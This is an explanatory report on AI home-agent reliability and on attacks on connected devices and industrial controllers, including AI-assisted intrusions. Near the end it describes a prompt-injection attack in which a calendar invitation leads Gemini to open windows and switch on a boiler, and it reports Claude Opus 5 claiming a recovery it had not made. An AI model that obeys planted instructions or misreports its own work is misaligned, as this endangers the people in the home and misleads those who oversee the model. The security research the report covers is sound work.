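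No system scored above 50% on LEGO building. A structure passed only if every brick was within 3 mm and 10 degrees of its target, with all its studs connected, and the finished structure stood without support. The set had 20 structures, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true success rate of about 30% to 70%. Even so, the gap between the LEGO and home scores is too wide to be due to chance.

Much of the trouble was visual. The agents could not reliably tell from camera images whether two bricks had locked together or merely overlapped. In the separate task of identifying objects, they took no more steps on average when an object was heavily hidden than when it was in plain view, even though they needed to look harder.

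Dai and colleagues also examined cases in which a structure slipped or fell during assembly. GPT-6 recovered in 4 of 10 cases and missed or misread the problem in 1. Claude Opus 5 recovered in 5 of 10 and missed or misread it in 2. With failed recoveries included, the published counts add up to 6 for GPT-6 and 11 for Claude rather than 10 for each, so they are more useful as examples than as rates. In one of Claude's cases, the supporting bricks had moved about 7 cm. Claude reported that it had recovered but still planned to place the next brick where the support used to be.

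Using two arms at once caused further mistakes. The models did so in 15 of 50 cases and failed in 7 of those 15. GPT-6's failures were collisions between the arms, whereas Claude's usually came from not holding a piece steady with one arm while working on it with the other.

### Why devices are harder than files

An agent that edits a file can immediately read it back and see exactly what it wrote. If the edit breaks a program, the agent can restore the old version and try again repeatedly.

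Physical effects take time, so an agent has to decide when to check the result. If it checks a hot bedroom too soon after lowering the air conditioner's target temperature, it may lower the target again, and the owner will wake up cold.

Some effects are also permanent. Stopping a washing machine halfway through a hot cycle won't restore a jumper that has already shrunk. Even a reversible action may be hard to undo if the agent did not record the earlier setting. Turning a dimmed light off and on again, for example, may bring it back at full brightness.

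The agent also has to judge the result through sensors that may be wrong. An agent can read a file's contents directly, but it can only estimate a room's temperature from a thermometer reading. In SimuHome, a device's temperature sensor always follows the simulated room, so scores from simulated homes are probably too optimistic in this respect.

These benchmarks may also understate how reliably agents handle everyday requests, because their designers deliberately include contradictory, ambiguous and complicated ones, while many people mostly ask an agent to turn on a light or play music. None of the benchmarks measures how often each kind of request comes up in real homes.

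### What a 95% success rate means at home

Suppose a home receives 40 commands a day and its agent gets 95% of them right. The expected number of failures is

40 × 0.05 = 2 a day,

or about 730 a year. If the failures are independent, the household gets through a whole day without one only 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. At 99%, there would still be nearly three failures a week. To get down to one a month, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9%.

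The mix of commands matters as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94% of the simple one-device commands in SMH-Bench right, and 64% of the automations. If 36 of the 40 daily commands are simple and 4 set up automations, the expected failures are

36 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.36 = 3.6 a day.

Automations make up a tenth of the commands in this example but cause 40% of the failures. The newest models in these tests are GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and later models may well do better.

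A faulty automation also tends to do more harm than a single failed command, because it repeats. If an agent schedules the bathroom heater for 6 p.m. instead of 6 a.m., this counts as one failure in a benchmark, but the bathroom will be cold every morning until somebody finds the mistake.

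## How do outsiders take over connected devices, and what harm has followed?

A connected device carries out any command that passes its checks, whoever sent it. On many devices the only check is a password that thousands of identical devices share, and some have no check.

### Seven hundred French shops

On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders took over refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French shops and forced them to defrost, according to *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* (2026). Defrosting normally warms a freezer's coils briefly to melt the ice on them, but some cabinets reached 50 °C. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that French agencies later counted 700 affected sites, including butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories, and at least 15 fires. One supermarket owner estimated the total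 cost at tens of millions of euros, which would be tens of thousands per site.

Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* explains that shops connect their refrigerators to meet European rules, which require time-stamped temperature records and an alarm, and to let engineers find faults without a visit. But many shops had left the control page open to the whole internet. A few days before the attack, the security company IPinfo found 1,331 of these pages in France, more than in the rest of the world combined. Most had been at the same address since March. About 85% ran software with known flaws, and 527 belonged to old controllers that their maker, Danfoss, no longer supports.

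Danfoss blamed obsolete units and outdated software, according to The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026). Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, instead blamed internet exposure and weak passwords when he spoke to the Senate, Laurence reports in *Cyberattaque des frigos*. He did not think at that stage that the intruders had used the published flaws. If he is right, a shop with fully updated software and a weak password could have lost its food too.

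The age of the equipment still matters. A refrigeration controller can keep working for many years after its maker stops supporting it, and a shop has little reason to replace it while it works. Once support ends, nobody fixes the flaws that researchers continue to find.

The supply chain made the problem worse. The head of Coopérative U, where 80 shops were hit, said refrigeration contractors had supplied the Danfoss equipment. If a contractor installs the same controller with the same password in 50 shops, an intruder who gets into one can get into all 50. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, so the intruders had probably automated the changes.

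On 9 November, France accused Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit it links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, of the fridge attacks. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) lists the evidence as the servers the hackers used, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi. Iran called the accusations "baseless", according to WBJB's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). The Farsi is weak evidence because anyone can plant it. Servers also used in earlier attacks would be much stronger evidence, but Reuters could not establish exactly how France reached its conclusion.

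In October, Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners thought the first wave of attacks might be "kids messing around", partly because a hostile state would have had no reason to limit them to France. A second wave in November weakened that argument, hitting more than 100 sites across Europe. Staff at French blood banks had to move blood to other cold stores.

### Cameras and television boxes

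Most people who hijack a household device want its internet connection rather than its camera or motor. They add it to a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices that one attacker controls.

The best-known example, the malware Mirai, appeared in 2016. It searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, and tried to log in to them with factory usernames and passwords from a list of about 60 common pairs. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Restarting a camera removed Mirai, but the camera could be infected again within minutes if its password stayed the same. On some models, the maker had set a password that the owner could not change.

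The attackers used Mirai to send junk traffic from all the devices at once, which is called a distributed denial-of-service attack. On 21 October 2016, one such attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites. For parts of that day, many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix or Reddit. The three young men who wrote Mirai had earlier attacked companies hosting the video game Minecraft. They pleaded guilty in 2017. By then they had published the code, and other people were running their own versions.

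Later botnets are far more powerful. In late 2025 the network company Cloudflare recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits per second from Aisuru and Kimwolf, two related botnets. Mirai's attack on the journalist Brian Krebs, a record in 2016, had reached about 0.6. Kimwolf alone had infected some two million devices, mainly cheap Android television boxes. If two million devices had shared the 2025 attack equally, each would have sent

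31.4 trillion ÷ 2 million ≈ 16 million bits per second,

or about as much data as one high-quality video stream. Few owners would notice, especially since the attack lasted only 35 seconds. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities disrupted Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices.

A home router normally blocks strangers from opening a connection to a device behind it, so many makers of television boxes left the boxes almost unprotected against connections from inside the network. Kimwolf's operators got past the router by using residential proxies, services that pass paying customers' traffic through ordinary people's homes. Some boxes came with proxy software already installed.

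The owner of a hijacked camera may not notice the problem and has little incentive to fix it, because the camera still works and the attack harms someone else's website.

### Cars, and the power of their makers

In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two American security researchers, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from several miles away while the journalist Andy Greenberg drove it on a motorway. They reached the car's entertainment system over the mobile network and used that system to reach the CAN bus. They switched on the wipers, turned up the radio and cut the transmission, which slowed the Jeep to a crawl in traffic. They also disabled the brakes at low speed in a car park.

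Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. It could not send the repair over the air, so it mailed USB sticks to owners or asked them to visit a dealer. Meanwhile, the mobile operator blocked the route the researchers had used. The researchers had spent many months on the project and had bought a Jeep to study. Nobody is known to have used the flaw to hurt anyone.

Carmakers can now update many cars remotely, which lets them fix security flaws much faster. It also gives attackers a reason to target the carmaker. In November 2024 the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in a Subaru website meant for employees. With little more than a customer's surname and postcode, they could find a car, unlock it, start its engine and see a year of its past locations. They could do this for Subaru's connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan without tampering with the cars' software.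 Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report.

The Subaru flaw gave no control over steering or brakes, so it was less dangerous to a driver than the Jeep flaw. But it would have been more useful to a stalker or a thief, because it required no skill with car electronics and could target a specific person's car.

A maker can also use its access deliberately. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, and CNN reported that a remote lock stopped the thieves from starting them. In 2025 Ruter, which runs Oslo's public transport, tested a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and found that Yutong could reach the battery and power controls over a mobile connection. Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop the bus, but Ruter did not find that it had ever done so.

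A buyer who cuts off the maker's access to its devices removes the risk that the maker, or someone who has broken into the maker's systems, will disable the whole fleet at once. But somebody then has to install every fix by hand.

### Traffic signals in Michigan

Traffic signals had the same weaknesses in 2014, but they had a safeguard that the refrigerators and the Jeep lacked. In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena and colleagues (2014) studied a network of nearly 100 junctions that communicated by radio, with permission from a road agency in Michigan. The radios did not encrypt their messages, the equipment still had its factory usernames and passwords, and the signal controllers had a known software weakness. Anyone who joined the network at one junction could reach all the others. Dividing the network into separate parts (segmentation) would have limited an intruder to a few junctions.

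The researchers could change the lights on command. They could not show green in conflicting directions, because a separate safety unit switches the junction to flashing red to prevent this. Someone has to visit the cabinet to reset the unit, so an attacker who triggered it at every junction could cause long traffic jams. An attacker could also give one car green lights all the way across town.

The study describes a single network, which the agency has had more than a decade to improve. The finding about the separate unit remains the most relevant, because the unit works no matter how the intruder got in.

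### The 2026 attacks on American water systems

Stuxnet, the most famous attack on industrial equipment, took two governments years to develop. The United States and Israel built it to make Iranian nuclear centrifuges destroy themselves, as NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* recounts, and researchers discovered it in 2010. The centrifuge plant had no internet connection, so someone probably carried the program in on a USB stick. The program then showed the operators normal readings while it wrecked the machines.

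American water utilities have been much easier to attack. Hammer, a writer who reviewed official records of such attacks, reports that in November 2023 intruders got into an internet-connected controller that still had its factory password, at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. The intrusion was part of a campaign that reached at least 75 controllers, and US agencies attributed the campaign to a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In January 2024, a group linked to Russia made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for at least half an hour.

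The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. On 7 April, six US agencies issued a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026). It attributed a new campaign to Iranian-affiliated hackers, who had been disrupting PLCs in local government, water and energy since at least March. The hackers connected to exposed controllers with the programming software that Rockwell, the manufacturer, sells to engineers. They copied the controllers' programs and altered what operators saw on their screens. A few victims lost money or had to interrupt operations.

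Jacobs (2026) reports in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure* that the security company Censys found more than 5,200 Rockwell controllers exposed online, about three quarters of them in the United States.

A 22 July update to the advisory described more dangerous changes. The FBI said the hackers had also targeted Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers, and that some of their changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. At one site, they left the ordinary program running but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. An operator there might have seen nothing unusual until equipment failed.

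A different-looking wave of attacks began four days later, hitting more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. By 30 July utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since the 27th, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued with the Environmental Protection Agency. The attackers targeted two older Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. They changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, so the utilities could no longer monitor or control their equipment. At least one organisation also found changes to its controllers' programs at several sites.

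The effects depended on what each controller did. Operators who lost a controller that only reported a tank's level had no reading, but a pump that lost its controller could stop or keep running. Utilities reported lost pressure and flooding. Some towns told residents to boil their water because untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when pressure is lost. Utilities that could run their equipment by hand were better off, though some had to do so for a long time, according to CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency.

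CISA later said it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems in July, commonly through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). A modem is a cheap way to connect a pumping station that has no other line, but if it has a public address and no protection, anyone on the internet can reach the station. CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed modems that appear in no records, so a utility can check its main network carefully and still miss one.

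The FBI noticed that several victims had similar network setups from outside suppliers, as the French supermarkets had. WaterISAC, through which utilities share security information, advised utilities in *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) to get their own copy of each controller's program. A utility whose contractor holds the only copy may have to wait for the contractor before it can restore anything.

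#### Who did it

No government agency has publicly proved who carried out the July wave. SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* points out that the notices from the FBI, CISA and Minnesota did not name Iran. US intelligence officials said Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a firm conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). President Trump blamed Minnesota's government, while Governor Tim Walz blamed Iran.

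The timing and targets fit the spring campaign, but the methods fit less well. The April advisory described hackers who copied programs and falsified displays on newer Rockwell models, while most of the July victims were only locked out. One group could easily have done both, but the lockouts needed so little skill that many others could have done them.

Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* (2026) reports that in November the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in writing that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iran groups had targeted US networks since the war began, increasingly in sectors that include water. His statement describes the whole campaign and does not settle who attacked Minnesota.

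#### How much harm it did

Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, 2026). In August, CISA said that none of them had caused significant disruption, according to *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (SecureWorld, 2026), which goes further and calls the attacks largely attempts at reconnaissance and access. That description seems too mild for intrusions that locked operators out, flooded sites and led to boil-water notices, even if the effects were local and short-lived.

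The July attacks also reached only a small share of the sector. The 100 targets belonged to at most 100 of the roughly 50,000 U.S. water systems that serve communities all year, or about 0.2%. Many of the others may have the same weaknesses. Hammer cites a 2024 Environmental Protection Agency finding that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic security requirements, for example by never changing factory passwords.

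### Blocking messages without reading them

Encryption and good passwords would have stopped most of these attacks, but they do not guarantee that a message arrives. In *ICS-Sniper*, Mitra, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what an attacker could do to a plant that had both protections. They built two models of a six-stage water treatment plant whose SCADA software ran in the cloud. Both models simulated the water, pumps and valves, but one used real PLCs and the other used simulated ones.

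The attacker in this experiment controls a router between the plant and the cloud. The messages are encrypted, but the attacker can still see their size, direction and timing. Each PLC sends messages in a regular rhythm, which changes when its part of the plant moves to a new step, such as from filling a tank to emptying it. The attacker's software monitors this traffic for one full cycle of the plant, works out when the important steps happen, and discards messages around those moments in a later cycle.

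| Model | Messages blocked for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated PLCs, start of the cycle | 14 minutes | Clean water about 15 minutes late |
| Simulated PLCs, near the end | 14 minutes | A valve stayed open 9 minutes 11 seconds too long |
| Real PLCs, start of the cycle | 1 minute | Clean water 2 minutes late |

Each attack discarded less than 5% of the cycle's network traffic. Local control loops kept running, but one stage of the plant no longer received information about what another was doing. In the valve's case, the pump it worked with had stopped, but the message reporting this never arrived.

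Mitra and colleagues also ran eight attack detectors. In two of five trials, none raised an alarm while messages were being blocked, largely because the network detectors checked each message as it arrived and had nothing to check when messages stopped. A simple timer that raises an alarm after too long a silence might do better, but it would also raise false alarms on a poor connection.

The delays were modest. Mitra and colleagues estimate that a 15-minute delay would leave a plant pumping 100 gallons a minute 3,000 gallons short, though 15 minutes at that rate comes to only 1,500. Controlling the right router is also much harder than guessing a factory password, so the attacker is more likely to be an internet provider's employee or a hostile government than a teenager. The method requires a plant that works in distinct batches, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers discover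 a new cyber threat to water and energy networks*, and nobody has demonstrated it on a working utility.

### Could hijacked appliances black out a power grid?

A botnet of cameras can overwhelm a website because small flows of data add up, and small electrical loads can add up to disrupt a power grid. A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. If millions of appliances switched on together, the generators would slow down and the grid's frequency would fall. If it fell too far, generators would disconnect to protect themselves, which would make the shortage worse.

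In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated attacks that use hijacked appliances to raise demand on a power grid. In a small model of the western American grid, a sudden 30% rise in demand made every generator disconnect. They calculated that this would take about 90,000 air conditioners, or 18,000 electric water heaters, which each use about five times as much power. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1%, equivalent to about 210,000 air conditioners, overloaded one power line after another until 263 lines had failed and 86% of demand went unmet.

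Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They modeled a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, or buses, compared with nine in the small western model, and included the equipment that protects real grids. The most important protection is automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers when the frequency falls so that the rest keep their power. In their simulations, attacks could split the grid into separate parts and leave some customers without electricity, but the protections prevented a complete blackout.

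The reply is more convincing about large grids. The 90,000 air conditioners sound alarming mainly because the nine-bus model carries so little load, about 315 MW in total. On a hot day, demand in Texas can exceed 80,000 MW. At 1 kW per air conditioner, a 30% rise there would take

80,000 MW × 0.3 ÷ 1 kW = 24 million air conditioners,

or about two for every household in the state. Many would already be running in that heat, and an attacker cannot switch on an appliance that is already on. Texas also sheds up to 25% of its load in steps, starting when the frequency drops from 60 to 59.3 hertz.

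The Polish result is harder to dismiss because the attack would need only 210,000 air conditioners. But demand forecasts are often wrong by 1% or more, and a grid that could collapse after an error of that size would probably have done so without hackers. Operators also normally keep enough spare capacity to cover the sudden loss of a large power station, which is a bigger shock than the air conditioners would cause.

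Today's botnets are also made of the wrong devices for disrupting a power grid. If each of Kimwolf's two million television boxes used 5 watts, switching them all on would add 10 MW of demand. The French refrigerators are closer to what such an attack would need. Even if each of the 700 sites drew 100 kW, a high estimate for a butcher's shop, they would add up to 70 MW, or about 0.14% of a national demand of 50,000 MW. The attack on them damaged individual sites and had no reported effect on the grid.

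In 2015, Russian hackers used Ukrainian utilities' own control systems to open circuit breakers remotely. About 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours.

The argument about appliances is still unresolved. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) accepted that the protections can handle crude attacks, but found that an attacker who knew the state of the grid could do more damage by choosing when and where to switch devices on. Electric cars also reduce the number of devices an attacker would need. A home charger can draw 7 kW, so raising demand by 10% on that hot day in Texas would take about 1.1 million chargers instead of 8 million air conditioners.

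## How does AI change attacks on connected devices?

The intruders who spoiled food in French shops and locked American water utilities out of their own pumps needed little expertise. Damaging a pump without alerting its operator is harder, because the attacker has to understand the pump and the process around it. A language model can supply some of that knowledge. AI assistants also give attackers a new target, since someone who deceives one may be able to use the devices it controls.

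### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. According to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), the hackers looked for controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring software, could read and change a controller's memory.

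The agencies describe this as reconnaissance and capability development. They think the hackers were practising on particular device models and studying particular sites so they could cause disruption later. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The advisory reports no damage and doesn't name the hackers or the AI model. It also doesn't explain how the agencies knew AI had written the scripts.

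The targeted models include safety controllers, which stop a process before it becomes dangerous. An attacker who altered both a plant's ordinary controller and its safety controller would remove the kind of separate protection that the Michigan junctions had.

Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, connects the scripts to the attacks on American water systems, but the advisory does not. The July attacks involved Rockwell controllers, and no agency has publicly attributed them to AI. There is a looser connection, because US agencies had already listed Siemens equipment among the targets of Iranian-affiliated hackers, and Siemens notes that an update on 28 July singled out one of its S7 models. The same people could be behind the scripts and the attacks, but nobody has publicly shown that they are.

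### Booz Allen's robot arm

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, tested AI models' ability to attack real industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes the firm's isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, which imitated a factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real PLCs, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robot arm. The network had separate zones for the office and the machines. Booz Allen published preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm used two advanced models, which it did not name.

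The models received the network's address ranges and some general directions, but no engineering documents. They met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control, mapped its protected zones and movement limits, and moved it.

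People had to approve each use of a security flaw and each action that could have a physical effect, so the test does not show a model carrying out an attack with nobody involved. But the approvals were a safety rule rather than technical help, so they are only weak evidence that the models needed human help.

The SCADA test was probably the most worrying. A model first changed the wrong version of the operators' screens. When the displays didn't change, it found the right version and took over the control room screens. It also found a gateway that already had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. The model concluded that an attacker could command the equipment and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Stuxnet did this in its attack on Iran's centrifuges. Booz Allen's model only identified the possibility and, as Eurasia Review's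 *The Factory Is Still Running* points out, did not deceive a real operator with false measurements.

Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models or blocked some actions. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another route, so the "eight out of eight" figure includes objectives they reached only after several attempts. Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the factory, and the result needs independent replication.

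Models did much worse in an earlier government test. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models attempt a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The newest models, released by February 2026, completed fewer than two steps on average, and no run got past three. Across this test and another on an office network, performance kept improving as AISI gave the models more computing time. Booz Allen's better results may come from newer models, an easier plant or both, but outsiders can't tell because the firm has not named its models.

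### What Frenos measured

Frenos, a security company, tested only how well models plan attacks. It gave each of ten models information about an industrial target, the access an attacker already had, the available actions and the goal. The model had to put the actions in an order that would reach the goal, and the researchers used a simulator to check the plan. Because the models were given this information, the test did not measure how well they could explore an unfamiliar system.

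The study's 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulator runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The widely reported 90% refers to only the 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. If those attempts were divided equally among the models, each model made 252.

| Models | Success at planning |
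|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

A frontier model is one of the most advanced at the time. Frenos tested six frontier models, two American open-weight models and two foreign ones, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. No open-weight model scored above 36.2%, so the three models near 90% must all have been frontier models. The list of results in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) uses the word "frontier" only for the three models that scored between 17.9% and 31.9%, which makes it look as if frontier models did badly.

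Results for frontier models ranged from 17.9% to 92.9%. Frenos did not name the models, so it is unclear whether the weaker ones planned badly or refused to help.

A low score can also hide some ability. Frenos separately measured how many attack routes a model found at least once. Suppose a model succeeds in 32% of its attempts on every route and gets five independent tries at each. It would find

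1 − 0.68⁵ ≈ 85%

of the routes. An attacker would still need some way of telling the good plans from the bad ones. Frenos had a simulator for this, but an attacker who tries a bad plan on a real plant may set off an alarm. Some of the failed plans skipped necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

Frenos used a simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one could have raised the scores. Another Booz Allen test, on an office network, suggests the same. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 on its own, while the leading model, Claude Mythos, scored 80. With a harness built for attacks, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos.

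The low scores of the open-weight models are only temporarily reassuring. Anyone can run these models on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor requests or close accounts. In July 2026, AISI found that the best of them trailed frontier models by four to seven months on cyberattack tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. It did not test industrial planning specifically.

### An intruder at a Mexican water utility

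Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies, using Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials. According to Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026), the operational technology (OT) security firm Dragos helped to investigate. It examined the intrusion at Monterrey's municipal water utility.

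The intruder was already inside the utility's office network. Claude had been given no background on industrial systems, but it recognised one interface as a gateway towards the plant's equipment and an important target. It then tried to guess the password and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls, according to Smart Water Magazine's *Cybersecurity firm Dragos finds AI models helped attackers*.

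This attack is better evidence than a laboratory test that AI can steer a real intruder towards industrial equipment. It also shows an ordinary defence working. Dragos found little new in the techniques, many of which are well documented online, but was struck by how quickly the models used them. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the intruder and refined it during the attack.

### How much difference AI makes to attackers

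Booz Allen, Frenos and Dragos all sell security services, so they benefit when plant owners worry about AI. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises its team for protecting industrial sites. Frenos sells simulated attacks on industrial networks. Its advisory board includes Dragos's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, according to 01net's *Frenos Closes $1.52 Million*, so Frenos and Dragos are not fully independent of each other. The findings may still be right, and the firms reported failures as well as successes.

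Most of the experts Sabin interviewed in August said that AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need but does not change how they break in. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to buy a controller or study its manuals. Now they can use a model to learn how the device works. The tests support this view, since Booz Allen's models mostly used factory passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer could have done.

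AI can reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but whether that matters depends on why attacks that wreck equipment have been so rare. Help Net Security, drawing on a summary by the security company Kaspersky, argues that many people have wanted to destroy a plant but few have known how, because learning takes years in the industry. If that is right, a model that supplies the knowledge could lead to many more serious attacks without finding any new flaws. Simpler attacks, such as changing the password on an exposed controller, never required much expertise and can be done without AI.

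Saving time matters for simple attacks too. Suppose a specialist needs three days to understand an unfamiliar site. A team of five, each working 240 days a year, could study

5 × 240 ÷ 3 = 400 sites a year.

If an AI agent needs an hour per site, ten agents running day and night could study the same 400 sites in under two days. A small utility could once hope that nobody would bother to attack it. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 39% of respondents had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed industrial devices, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). But automated scanning is much older than language models (Mirai did it in 2016), and the respondents may not have known how much of what they saw involved AI.

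However, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, measured how much AI helped people carry out whole attacks and mostly found no statistically significant benefit. They used models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

AI may not remain limited to exploiting old weaknesses either. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated office network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run and devised new techniques. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the cost of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168.

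The conditions helped the models because AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network contained no industrial equipment. But the Monterrey intruder approached the water plant through an office network, so better attacks on office networks would put more plants at risk.

None of these tests shows AI damaging a working plant. Ruining a chemical process is harder than moving a robot arm, because an attacker might have to know how quickly a tank fills, what an operator would notice and when an independent safety system would intervene. A real plant also differs from a laboratory in ways that a model can discover only by making mistakes, which may expose the attack. Attackers have flooded American water sites and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days in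 2026, but Help Net Security noted in its report on the Booz Allen test that nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

### The same models in defenders' hands

Defenders can use AI to find a plant's weaknesses before an attacker does. In the summer of 2025, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude re-create attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Staff can then change a defence and rerun the attack to see whether the change worked.

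The time saved is an estimate that leaves out the work of building the harness, which came with ready-made tools for the attack. Another caveat is that Anthropic makes Claude, the model tested. Still, the test used Claude Sonnet 4, which is much weaker than the models available now.

Spotting an attack in progress seems to be harder for AI than carrying one out. In April, Simbian, a company that sells AI security products, tested 11 models on finding signs of an attack in realistic records of network activity. None earned a passing score, according to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026), though newer models may do better. Part of the difficulty is that an attacker needs only one working route, while a defender has to pick out a few suspicious events among a huge number of harmless ones.

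Repairs are another limit. An AI system might find 50 flaws in a water plant overnight, but the utility still has to test each fix and may have to stop a pump to install it. Industrial equipment can malfunction when it receives unexpected messages, so even scanning it for weaknesses carries some risk. The US Department of Energy has built a testbed called Stormbreaker where it can try language models and agents on power systems and operational technology (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

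In the SANS survey, the people responsible for industrial security said the biggest limits on using AI for defence were a lack of skills or resources and doubts about whether they could trust it. Only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack.

### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

An attacker can also manipulate the AI assistant that operates the devices instead of attacking them directly. In prompt injection, the attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the owner's request and any emails or web pages it fetches as a single sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to ignore instructions in the fetched material, but labels don't guarantee that it will.

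*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini, Google's assistant. One began with a calendar invitation that had instructions for the model hidden in its ordinary text fields. The attack took effect only when the owner asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini read the planted text along with the real appointments. The researchers got Gemini to operate the lights, open the windows and switch on a boiler through its connection to Google Home.

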